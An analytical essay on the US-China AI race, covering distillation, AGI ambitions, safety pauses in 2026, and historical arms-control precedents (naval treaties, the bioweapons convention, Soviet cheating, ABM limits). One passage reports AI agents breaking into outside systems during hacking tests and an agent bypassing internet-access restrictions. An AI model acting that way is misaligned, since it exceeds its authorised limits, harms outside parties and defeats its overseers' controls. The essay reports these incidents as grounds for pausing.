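In distillation, a developer sends a better model a very large number of questions, collects the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. American officials say that Chinese companies use it to steal from American companies, and in the summer of 2026 the administration was considering a ban on Chinese models, according to Mint's *How America's dizzying AI strategy plays into China's hands*. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

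Distillation could explain why some Chinese models are stronger at some skills than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers it as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. A model trained on another's answers might learn the skills that appear often in those answers and miss the rest. But having less compute or tuning a model to public tests could also produce this pattern. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much Chinese progress depends on distillation.

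Copying matters for the race because a follower that copies will slow down if the leader does. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (2026), by a scholar of international relations and technology, argues that slowing AI in the United States would slow it in China too. If so, American developers could slow down by more than their measured lead without falling behind. The argument is weaker for Chinese companies that do original research, and weaker still if they can find better ways to use the compute they have. American companies are making copying harder. Anthropic described new defences in October, and several developers now hide the reasoning their models write out before answering. Those defences may increase the American lead, but they would also make Chinese progress depend less on American progress.

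### Whether China is racing to AGI

If Beijing believed that AGI was close and would decide who dominates the world, it would probably have let in the 600,000 H200 chips in Hong Kong. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed, together they could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than 300 times what Epoch thinks Moonshot AI used to train Kimi K2.5.

Beijing had other reasons to refuse the chips. It reportedly worried that they might contain hidden vulnerabilities, since the tariff arrangement routes them through the United States, and it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. A government that expected the race to AGI to be long rather than short might also accept slower progress now so that nobody could cut off its supply later.

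China's published plans also give priority to using AI widely. The headline targets in the State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 are for adoption rather than for building AGI. They call for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, did call for attention to what official translations render as artificial general intelligence, but the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot.

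Some Chinese companies are more explicit. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said in interviews that its goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was the company's main aim in AI. These statements may be exaggerated, since they help attract investors and engineers. Even if they are sincere, the companies depend on a government that has prevented them from obtaining several hundred thousand advanced chips.

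In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that China is racing to reach AGI. McGuire thinks that Beijing is driven mainly by fear of falling further behind the United States, which could be true whether or not Chinese leaders believe in AGI.

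After their talks in May 2026, Trump said that Xi had described the two countries as "fighting for it" (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi*). This is some evidence of Xi's own view, but Trump was paraphrasing, and "it" could mean leadership in any kind of AI.

A few Chinese companies are probably trying to build AGI, while their government seems to care more about widespread use of AI and independence from American suppliers. The government's priorities could change if Chinese leaders came to believe that an American company was about to build AGI. Until then, China might find it easy to keep a promise not to race to AGI, because the promise would change so little. A promise to limit the data centres that China wants for its factories and hospitals would be harder to keep.

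### The race argument in Washington

American politicians often cite China as a reason to avoid regulating AI. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". In November he told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

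In the same interview he said that China "has no guardrails", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. This is false, because China has had binding rules since 2023 for companies that offer generative AI to the public, and many of them must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A fairer criticism would be that these rules mostly concern content and consumer services, and do little to limit how quickly a company can develop a more capable model.

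It's harder to tell how much the argument has changed American policy. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* calls Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity "largely toothless" and reports that officials were wary of undercutting the American lead. But it also reports that Trump was reluctant to impede hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and he has dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax, so he might have opposed strict rules even without a Chinese competitor. His administration also approved the H200 sales, which a government that put its lead over China above everything else probably wouldn't have done.

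Amodei uses the race argument differently. He wants to slow down, but writes that democracies can do so only by as much as their lead over China. If American developers went at half speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, an eight-month lead would last 16 months and a four-month lead only eight. If Chinese developers slowed to three-quarters speed because they had less to copy, the eight-month lead would last 32 months. How long a one-sided slowdown could last therefore depends heavily on the disputed questions of how large the lead is and how much Chinese developers gain from copying.

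In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needs to be in AI, and getting no clear answer. Many wanted stricter export controls first, so that the country could feel comfortable slowing down later. Qian argues that the required lead keeps growing because people add other fears to the measured gap, and mistake China's ambitions for achievements or its resources for useful capabilities. This is one researcher's reading of conversations and public debate, but it identifies a weakness in the plan to get ahead and then slow down, because a government that never names a sufficient lead can always postpone slowing down.

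### American rivals and the pauses of 2026

The same reasoning now appears in companies' safety rules. Anthropic had once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company replaced that promise with a policy that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Because the policy itself refers to competitors, it is unusually direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment. It isn't evidence about China in particular, since the competitor could be another American company.

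American companies are each other's closest rivals. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. They scored 155.3 and 155.9 on Epoch's index, a difference of about two weeks' progress. Two weeks later, Google released a model that scored 156.6, and OpenAI had released another model by 5 March. The best Chinese model on the index in early February, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.2. If small leads make developers careless, as Armstrong and colleagues' model implies, the race among American companies was the more dangerous one in early 2026. An agreement with China would not end that race unless the US government also restrained American companies.

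Even so, some of these companies slowed down. During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

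In September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause of training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, with no fixed end (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It then shelved the October release of a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

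Both companies paused without waiting for China to slow down first, so competition does not make pausing impossible. But the pauses followed embarrassing accidents, and the summer ones lasted only weeks, which is too short to show up in estimates that can't distinguish a four-month lead from an eight-month one. There is no sign that the companies lost the lead by pausing, since by late November Tom's Hardware thought China was falling further behind.

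In his September essay, Amodei proposed more lasting measures, with outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between the companies on their pace, and then cooperation between countries. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. Amodei wrote that the most effective way to slow it would be to regulate every American company at the frontier, because regulation would cover those that won't cooperate voluntarily. The main obstacle to such regulation is in Washington, although politicians give Chinese competition as one of their reasons for refusing.

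In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity might not keep control of superintelligence. VOA reports that Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump opposes any rules that would "control or stifle" the technology.

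## The naval treaties of 1922–1936

In 1921 the United States was in a naval arms race with Britain and Japan, its allies in the First World War. It could probably have won, but it proposed to stop. Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history. Japan's parliament had voted for eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, which were faster than battleships but had similar guns. Britain, which still had the biggest fleet, planned battlecruisers larger than any battleship then afloat.

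Britain, Japan and the United States did not want to pay for a naval arms race. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) concludes that economic self-interest did at least as much as the desire for peace to produce naval agreements. The First World War had drained Britain's finances, and Japan probably lacked the industry to keep up. The United States could afford the ships, but few American voters or politicians wanted them. President Warren Harding still used the prospect of a race as a threat. According to the historian Roger Dingman, in a 2010 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Harding planned to talk sweetly to the other powers first, and if that failed, "we'll say 'God damn you, it's a race!'"

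### The bargain at Washington

Five countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It set limits in tons of displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. In this section, "capital ships" means battleships and battlecruisers.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships as a share of the US limit |
|---|---|---|---|
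| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The signatories also agreed to a "building holiday", in which they would start no capital ships for ten years from November 1921, with a few exceptions, including two new ships for Britain. The treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gave the United States, Britain and Japan six months from its entry into force to make their surplus ships unfit for war, and 18 months to finish disposing of them, usually by sinking them or breaking them up.

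Under these rules the three countries scrapped or cancelled 70 capital ships: 30 American, 23 British and 17 Japanese. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) puts the tonnage given up at 771,000 for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. The total equals about 50 ships of the largest size the treaty allowed, though many of the ships given up were old or unfinished.

Japan's naval planners wanted more than 60% because they had calculated that they needed 70% of the enemy's strength to win in their home waters, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019). Japan accepted the lower figure in return for a ban on new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. The ban covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Japan's outlying islands, but not Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet that crossed the ocean to fight Japan would therefore arrive without a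 strong base nearby. The ban reversed the security dilemma by making it harder for these navies to attack one another, so each country could feel safe with fewer ships.

The ratio was also better for Japan than it looked. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the limits would shrink the American fleet too. In an unlimited race, American shipyards could have left Japan with much less than 60% of American strength. But many Japanese officers took the ratio as an insult, and a rival admiral, Katō Kanji, spent the next decade organising against it.

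### From battleships to cruisers

The signatories largely kept the central promise. Navies scrapped ships "precisely as the treaty directed", according to Dingman, and neither the United States nor Japan started another battleship until 1937.

But the treaty did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a country could build. Hughes, Harding's secretary of state, had wanted to apply the same ratio to smaller warships, but Britain and France refused. The only restriction on cruisers was that none could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. Navies responded by making the maximum size their standard design, because a smaller cruiser might have to fight a rival's largest.

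Designers also looked for gaps in the definitions. An aircraft carrier counted towards a country's total only if it weighed more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the Ryūjō to weigh less. The official measure of weight left out fuel and reserve boiler water. British designers used such water in the layers that protected their two new battleships against torpedoes, and this part of the protection did not count towards the ships' official weight.

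A conference in Geneva in 1927 tried to limit cruisers and failed. The United States wanted fewer, larger ships with 8-inch guns, while Britain wanted more, smaller ones with 6-inch guns, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Three years later, with the Depression squeezing every budget, the London Naval Treaty set these limits, as EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* records:

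| Country | Heavy cruisers, up to 8-inch guns (tons) | Light cruisers, up to about 6-inch guns (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 | 143,500 |
| Britain | 146,800 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 108,400 | 100,450 |

Japan again got about 60% of the American strength in heavy cruisers, the ships its admirals cared about most, but nearly 70% across all the smaller types. To soften the first figure, the United States agreed to finish its last heavy cruisers late, so Japan would have 72% of the American strength in 1935 and fall towards 60% only afterwards. The treaty also closed the loophole for small carriers and extended the building holiday to the end of 1936. France and Italy did not accept its limits on cruisers.

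The holiday on building battleships was real for the United States and Japan, although competition shifted to cruisers and submarines. Arms Control Wonk goes too far in calling the holiday a fiction because of that shift. The shift also made competition cheaper, since a 10,000-ton cruiser cost much less than a 35,000-ton battleship.

### How they judged compliance without inspectors

The treaties required each country to tell the others when it began a replacement capital ship or carrier, and to report the ship's weight, length, width and depth in the water. They provided for no inspections, but other governments could compare these reports with newspapers, published budgets and the observations of their naval attachés (officers posted to embassies). Munson describes American naval intelligence using its attachés to compile figures on foreign spending, building programmes and existing warships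 in preparation for the Washington conference.

These methods work well for counting battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, but badly for estimating a ship's weight. An extra 1,000 tons would make a typical heavy cruiser sit only about 40 centimetres lower in the water, and fuel has a bigger effect. The American cruiser Pensacola weighed 9,100 tons by the treaty's measure but about 11,500 fully loaded. A foreign officer who saw such a ship sitting low in port could not tell whether it was carrying illegal armour or just a full load of fuel.

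Several countries took advantage of this:

| Ships | Limit per ship (tons) | Approximate actual weight (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's Zara-class cruisers | 10,000 | More than 11,000 | More than 10% |
| Italy's Littorio-class battleships | 35,000 | More than 40,000 | More than 14% |
| Japan's Myōkō-class cruisers | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10% |
| Japan's Mogami-class cruisers | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10% |
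| America's two Lexington-class carriers | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% |

Italy misreported the weight of its ships. Japan announced the Mogami class at 8,500 tons each. This concealed more than the table shows, because the cruisers also counted towards the limit on total tonnage set in London. If all four ships were 2,500 tons heavier than announced, the hidden weight came to a tenth of Japan's allowance for light cruisers. Whether the United States broke the rules is more debatable. It relied on a clause that let countries add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines when they rebuilt existing ships, and applied it to carriers that it was still converting from battlecruisers.

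The British discovered at least one breach by accident. In 1936 the Italian cruiser Gorizia went to Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and they found that it was well over the tonnage limit.

France broke the rules openly. The treaty allowed it to build 70,000 tons of new battleships before the treaty expired. By 1935 France had more than that under construction, and in December 1936 it began another battleship of 35,000 tons. When Britain objected, France pointed out that Britain had just agreed to let Germany exceed the naval limits in the Treaty of Versailles.

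No country left the Washington treaty because another had built overweight ships. The violations gave individual ships an advantage, but a 10% excess in some cruisers could not overturn a ratio of five to three. An extra battleship might have made a bigger difference, but outsiders could have detected it.

### Japan gives notice

Japanese supporters of the London treaty suffered for backing it. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get it approved, and six weeks later a gunman shot him. He eventually died of his wounds. Katō Kanji's allies then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential positions in the navy. In 1931 Japan invaded Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and by 1934 it was demanding the same naval limit as the United States and Britain.

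On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. The treaty required two years' notice and could not end before 31 December 1936, so Japan acted almost as late as it could while still leaving on the earliest permitted date. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito rejected the ratio system but said that Japan had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement". Two months earlier, Japan's naval staff had asked for designs for a battleship far larger than the treaty allowed.

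Japan's withdrawal from the 1922 naval treaty was lawful. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, accepted as secretary of state that any nation may decline to renew a treaty, and noted that the limits would stay in force for two more years. According to a diplomatic telegram published by the U.S. State Department, Japan had a legal right to leave the naval treaty but acted illegally when it violated the Nine-Power Treaty on China, which it had signed on the same day.

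Japan's delegates walked out of a final conference in London on 15 January 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty that March. It lowered the limit on battleship guns from 16 inches to 14, but an escape clause would restore the 16-inch limit if any of the Washington signatories had not accepted the lower one by April 1937, and Japan did not accept it.

### Whether the treaties failed

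The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which argues against signing limits on AI, treats this as a warning. By its account, the treaty appeared to work for about a decade, but when Japan withdrew in 1934 and began unrestricted construction, the other signatories were left with navies organised around limits that Japan no longer recognised. On this view, the treaty merely rearranged the competition to favour the country most willing to leave.

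Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, but the limits bound it until the end of 1936, and it largely observed them apart from building overweight cruisers. One country's notice ended the treaty for all five, so Japan could not leave while the others remained bound. The United States began the battleship North Carolina in October 1937, eight days before Japan began the giant Yamato, and finished it eight months sooner. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, it had ten battleships in service to the United States' 17. That was 59%, almost exactly the 60% ratio that Japan had left the treaty to escape.

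The treaty was not the main reason the American fleet was small, either. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study notes that the United States stayed below its limits, and that public opinion made it hard to start building again even once no treaty was possible. Under President Calvin Coolidge, for example, Congress authorised eight large cruisers but funded only two. This evidence supports a better argument than the one R Street makes. An agreement can encourage voters to think a danger has passed, and the country with the more relaxed public may be slower to respond when the agreement ends. Even so, Congress approved more than 100 new ships in 1934, before Japan gave notice.

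The ban on fortifications is the strongest evidence against the treaty. Samuel Eliot Morison, an American admiral and historian, blamed the naval treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless and the navy less prepared. But Congress might not have fortified the islands in the 1920s anyway. In 1939, more than two years after the ban ended, it refused to pay for even modest harbour works on Guam.

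Historians today judge the treaties more favourably. According to Dingman, they generally agree that the limits improved relations and reduced military spending but did not end the rivalry between navies. Dingman also argues that the limits helped the American navy by pushing it to develop better carriers and submarines, while Japan's navy became so preoccupied with ratios and one decisive battle that it neglected intelligence and anti-submarine defence.

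The treaty probably caused a large part of the restraint, though not all of it. Senators were already trying to cut the money for American battleships before the conference met, so the United States might have cancelled some of its 771,000 tons anyway. But Japan and Britain would have been less likely to cancel their own ships without a promise that the others would do the same.

The evidence favours the historians over R Street. The treaty stopped a costly race in the most powerful weapons for about fourteen years, and everyone had two years' warning before it ended. It did not make Japan content with its place in the Pacific. Japan's leaders accepted the limits in 1922 to save money, but their successors found them intolerable because they wanted an empire and were willing to pay for the ships. Leaving the treaty brought Japan no lasting gain in battleships, but by December 1941 it had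 more aircraft carriers than the United States, and it used six of them to attack Pearl Harbor.

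## The ban on biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, gave countries no right to inspect each other's laboratories. Nobody could tell from outside whether a laboratory was making a vaccine or a weapon, whereas a naval attaché could count battleships from the shore. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, signed it, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

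### What the convention forbids

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins (poisons that living things make) in types and quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up equipment designed to use germs or toxins as weapons. They must destroy anything forbidden that they already have, or turn it to peaceful use.

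The convention does not ban any germ outright. A laboratory may keep a dangerous one to develop a vaccine or test protective masks. Its purpose and the amount it keeps determine whether it is breaking the convention, which sets no numerical limit.

A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Only Russia has ever made such a complaint. In 2022 it alleged that the United States was running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for its proposed investigation.

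Britain, which first proposed the convention, had wanted at least a right to investigate alleged attacks. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspectors. The United States didn't insist on them, partly because its officials doubted that inspectors could find a hidden programme, and partly because they had already decided the weapons weren't worth having.

President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in November 1969, more than two years before the convention opened for signature. His advisers thought that germs acted too slowly and unpredictably to be much use in battle, and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also worried that an American arsenal would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. Nixon had political reasons too. A nerve gas test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep the year before and turned many Americans against the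 army's chemical and biological work. By 1973 the United States had destroyed its stocks.

The convention therefore required the United States to give up almost nothing, and American compliance is weak evidence of how a government behaves when it wants the weapon. The Soviet government did want biological weapons, and if it believed Nixon, it had little reason to fear that the United States would respond with its own.

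### Biopreparat

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In 1973, a year after signing the convention and two years before it came into force, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, which developed these weapons for the defence ministry. Officially, Biopreparat was a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. It did make some, which helped to explain its buildings, purchases and thousands of biologists. Officials wrote false accounts, known as legends, of each institute's work, and many junior employees never learned the real purpose.

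Estimates of Biopreparat's staff range from about 30,000 to 40,000. Estimates for the whole programme, which included military laboratories and institutes under other ministries, go up to about 65,000. These totals are rough because they depend heavily on accounts from former insiders and it's hard to decide whether to count people who worked mostly on ordinary vaccines.

American satellites photographed some of the sites. In 1975, the year the convention came into force, the Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had seen construction at suspected biological weapons plants. But vaccine factories also need large tanks and tight security, so the pictures could justify suspicion but not prove that the plants were making weapons.

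### The Sverdlovsk accident

On 2 April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Officials blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, took away the hospital's records. Rumours reached the West through Russian émigrés. In March 1980, while the convention's members were holding their first review conference in Geneva, the American government asked the Soviet government what had happened, and it again blamed infected meat.

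The story was plausible because anthrax does infect livestock in that region. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to give up biological weapons, thought it might well be true until he investigated in Sverdlovsk in 1992. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the germs. Meselson's team then found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the military compound on the day of the release. The team published this in 1994, 15 years after the accident.

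Washington had meanwhile damaged its own case. The first American report to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking the convention dates from January 1984, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). By then American officials had also accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying toxins in South-East Asia. Meselson and other scientists found that much of the supposed toxin was probably bee droppings. People who knew this had a reason to doubt the true charge about Soviet laboratories.

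### Two defectors and an admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western intelligence had imagined. The American and British governments complained to Moscow privately. They wanted Mikhail Gorbachev's cooperation on nuclear weapons and German reunification, and a public accusation might have weakened him. In January 1991 he let an American and British team visit four Biopreparat sites. The visitors saw equipment they thought had no civilian use, but their hosts kept denying that the work was for weapons.

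The denials ended after the Soviet Union collapsed. In April 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. The next month he told a newspaper that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Later that year Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, left for the United States, where he became known as Ken Alibek and gave the fullest insider's account of the programme.

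Pasechnik defected 16 years after Biopreparat was founded, and Yeltsin's admission came three years later. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme during that time. This weakens the hope that an insider would quickly expose a secret AI project, although Soviet scientists were under far more surveillance than most AI researchers are and could rarely travel abroad.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to inspect one another's sites. Western teams visited civilian laboratories in Russia, and Russian teams visited sites in the other two countries, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The three governments then had to agree on rules for visiting military laboratories, but Russia would not open its own on terms the others accepted, and the process petered out in the mid-1990s. The U.S. State Department says that Russia's main military sites remain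 closed and that Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme.

Part of the programme did end. Kazakhstan, which became independent in 1991, let the United States pay to dismantle a huge Soviet production plant on its territory.

### Why Moscow cheated

Many Soviet officials assumed that Nixon's announcement was a trick. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by using double agents to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. If he is right, a deception meant to waste Soviet money contributed to Soviet violations of a treaty that the United States was keeping.

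Alibek says that until December 1991 he believed the United States still had a biological weapons programme. That month he toured former American weapons sites and found that nobody had done weapons work there in years. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report that the Americans were cheating. By then, at least, the accusation was useful to people who may not have believed it.

People in the Soviet weapons programme had careers to protect. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading molecular biologist, told the Soviet leadership that the new science of genetics could produce better weapons. Stalin's government had suppressed genetics for years, and military money offered Soviet biologists a way to catch up. Once Biopreparat existed, several ministries and tens of thousands of jobs depended on it.

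Suspicion of an American programme probably doesn't fully explain the Soviet one. A government that mainly feared American weapons had good reason to want inspectors in American laboratories, yet Soviet leaders had opposed inspections, partly because they disliked letting foreigners into any secret site. But the lack of inspectors also let them cheat at little risk, since they could hide the work within a civilian industry and had a veto in the Security Council. When the breach finally came to light, the Soviet Union faced only a private complaint.

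### The inspection protocol

After Yeltsin's admission, the convention's members negotiated a protocol to add the checks it lacked. The protocol would have required each country to declare its most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits to them, and admit investigators when another member had serious suspicions. The talks went on for seven years, according to Responsible Statecraft, until President George W. Bush's administration rejected the protocol in 2001.

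American officials said that a determined cheat could hide its work from visiting inspectors. They also feared that inspectors would learn the secrets of American drug companies and of the country's defences against biological attack. This is the trade-off between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. It was especially awkward for the United States, which had the most biotechnology to protect. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed secret American research projects that the government called defensive. Some arms control experts thought that parts of them broke the convention or came close to doing so.

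The American objection had some force. The team that toured Biopreparat in 1991 had Pasechnik's information and still left without a confession. United Nations inspectors in Iraq did better after the 1991 Gulf War, but they needed four years and powers that only a defeated country would accept. They could go almost anywhere and examine purchase records, and they showed that Iraq had imported far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons.

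The protocol might have failed even with American support. China, Iran and several others objected to parts of the text, including what it said about export controls.

### American findings on Russia and China

The U.S. State Department now accuses two members of violating the convention and has lesser concerns about two more:

| Country | American finding, 2025 | The country's annual reports to other members |
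|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme, in violation | Regularly state "nothing new to declare" |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme, in violation | One, in 1990, which declared nothing |
| China | Research raises concerns, and it may not have eliminated an old programme | Every year since 1989, with no mention of an old programme |
| Iran | Research raises concerns, and it has not given up its offensive intentions | Two since 2011, both incomplete |

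The department says that Russia "absorbed" the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and points to costly renovations at a military institute near Moscow that once studied viruses as weapons. Its charge against China is weaker. It believes China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and so continued it after joining the convention in 1984, but says it lacks the information to tell whether China ended it. It also judges that China probably has the ability to use public AI tools to help with biological weapons, which is not a claim that China has done so.

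Russia and China deny breaking the convention, and both have accused the United States of suspicious work. In 2022, Chinese officials refused for the second year in a row to meet about the American concerns, according to The Washington Times (2022).

Outsiders can't check most of this, because the State Department keeps much of its evidence secret. Earlier American claims are a reason for some caution. According to Arms Control Today, a report covering 2002 and 2003 named six countries as possessing or pursuing biological weapons, and two of them, Cuba and Syria, are not among the four above. In February 2003 the American government told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying largely on a defector who had made them up. Still, the finding on Russia is easier to believe than most, since Russia inherited a real programme and has kept the military sites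 closed.

### Verifying the ban with AI

In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant", but that the United States had taken no further action by December. The Trench's *a very thin gruel indeed* points out that Trump didn't explain which verification system he meant or what AI would do in it. In March 2026 DiNanno testified as under secretary of state that the administration wanted the system "in the very near term", but he didn't describe a design (DiNanno 2026, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*).

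AI could compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers, imports and satellite images, and flag any site that doesn't fit. If such a tool had existed in the 1970s, it might have flagged some of Biopreparat's institutes, but inspectors would still have needed permission to go inside. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, makes the more general point that AI cannot create a verification regime that the members haven't agreed to.

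Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are a long way from agreeing on how to strengthen it. A working group has been discussing this since 2023, and every member must consent to its report. At the group's August 2026 session, the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the text on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Russia and Iran had raised objections at recent sessions. By the end of August, members had at least informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft, but they had only five negotiating days left, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

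Adopting the draft in December would set up another group to study verification but would not bring inspectors. CBW Events reports that the group might meet for 20 days a year at a cost of about $600,000, roughly 30% of the convention's annual budget, which implies a budget of only about $2 million. CBW Events expects that substantive negotiations could follow the subsequent review conference, due in 2032.

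As CBW Events points out, a shared AI system might leak any secret information used to train it, and governments may not trust a conclusion if they can't see how the system reached it. A country accused on the basis of an American-made system's findings would also have an obvious reason to reject them.

China says it wants a binding protocol with effective verification, and repeated this in a policy paper in November 2025. That could be sincere, but it's also an easy position to take while other countries are blocking such a protocol.

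### The members that kept their word

The convention had 186 members at the end of 2024, and the United States raises no concern about 182 of them. CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons did not become widespread, as many people had feared they would. Governments that cheat take great trouble to hide it, which suggests that the ban makes open possession damaging to them.

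But most of the 182 probably never wanted biological weapons, so the convention may have had little to do with their compliance. The record is much worse among states that did want them. The Soviet Union broke its promise on an enormous scale, and South Africa, another member, ran a small secret programme in the 1980s. Iraq had signed but not ratified when it built its weapons. This list is biased, because a government that considered a programme and dropped it out of respect for the ban would have left little evidence.

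## American and Russian limits on nuclear missiles, 1972–2026

About six weeks after signing the ban on biological weapons in 1972, the Soviet Union agreed with the United States to limit long-range missiles and the defences against them. The same Soviet leaders who soon created Biopreparat mostly kept to these limits, probably because American satellites could count missile silos and the United States was ready to build more missiles if the Soviet Union did.

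### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 limited defences against missiles. If one country could shoot down most of the missiles fired at it, the other would want more missiles, so neither would accept a limit on missiles for long without a limit on defences. The treaty allowed each country to defend two areas, and after 1974 only one, with at most 100 interceptor missiles in each. The Soviet Union defended Moscow. The United States defended a missile base in North Dakota, but shut the system down within months of completing it.

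Neither side could inspect the other. Each relied on its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's, so the treaty concentrated on what satellites could see. A country might build interceptors quickly and in secret, but the radars that guide them are the size of large buildings and take years to finish. The treaty therefore required any new early-warning radar to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where it could warn of an attack but was badly placed to direct a defence of the interior.

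In mid-1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it would track satellites, which the treaty allowed, but it looked almost identical to their early-warning radars. President Ronald Reagan's administration told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later called it a violation without qualification.

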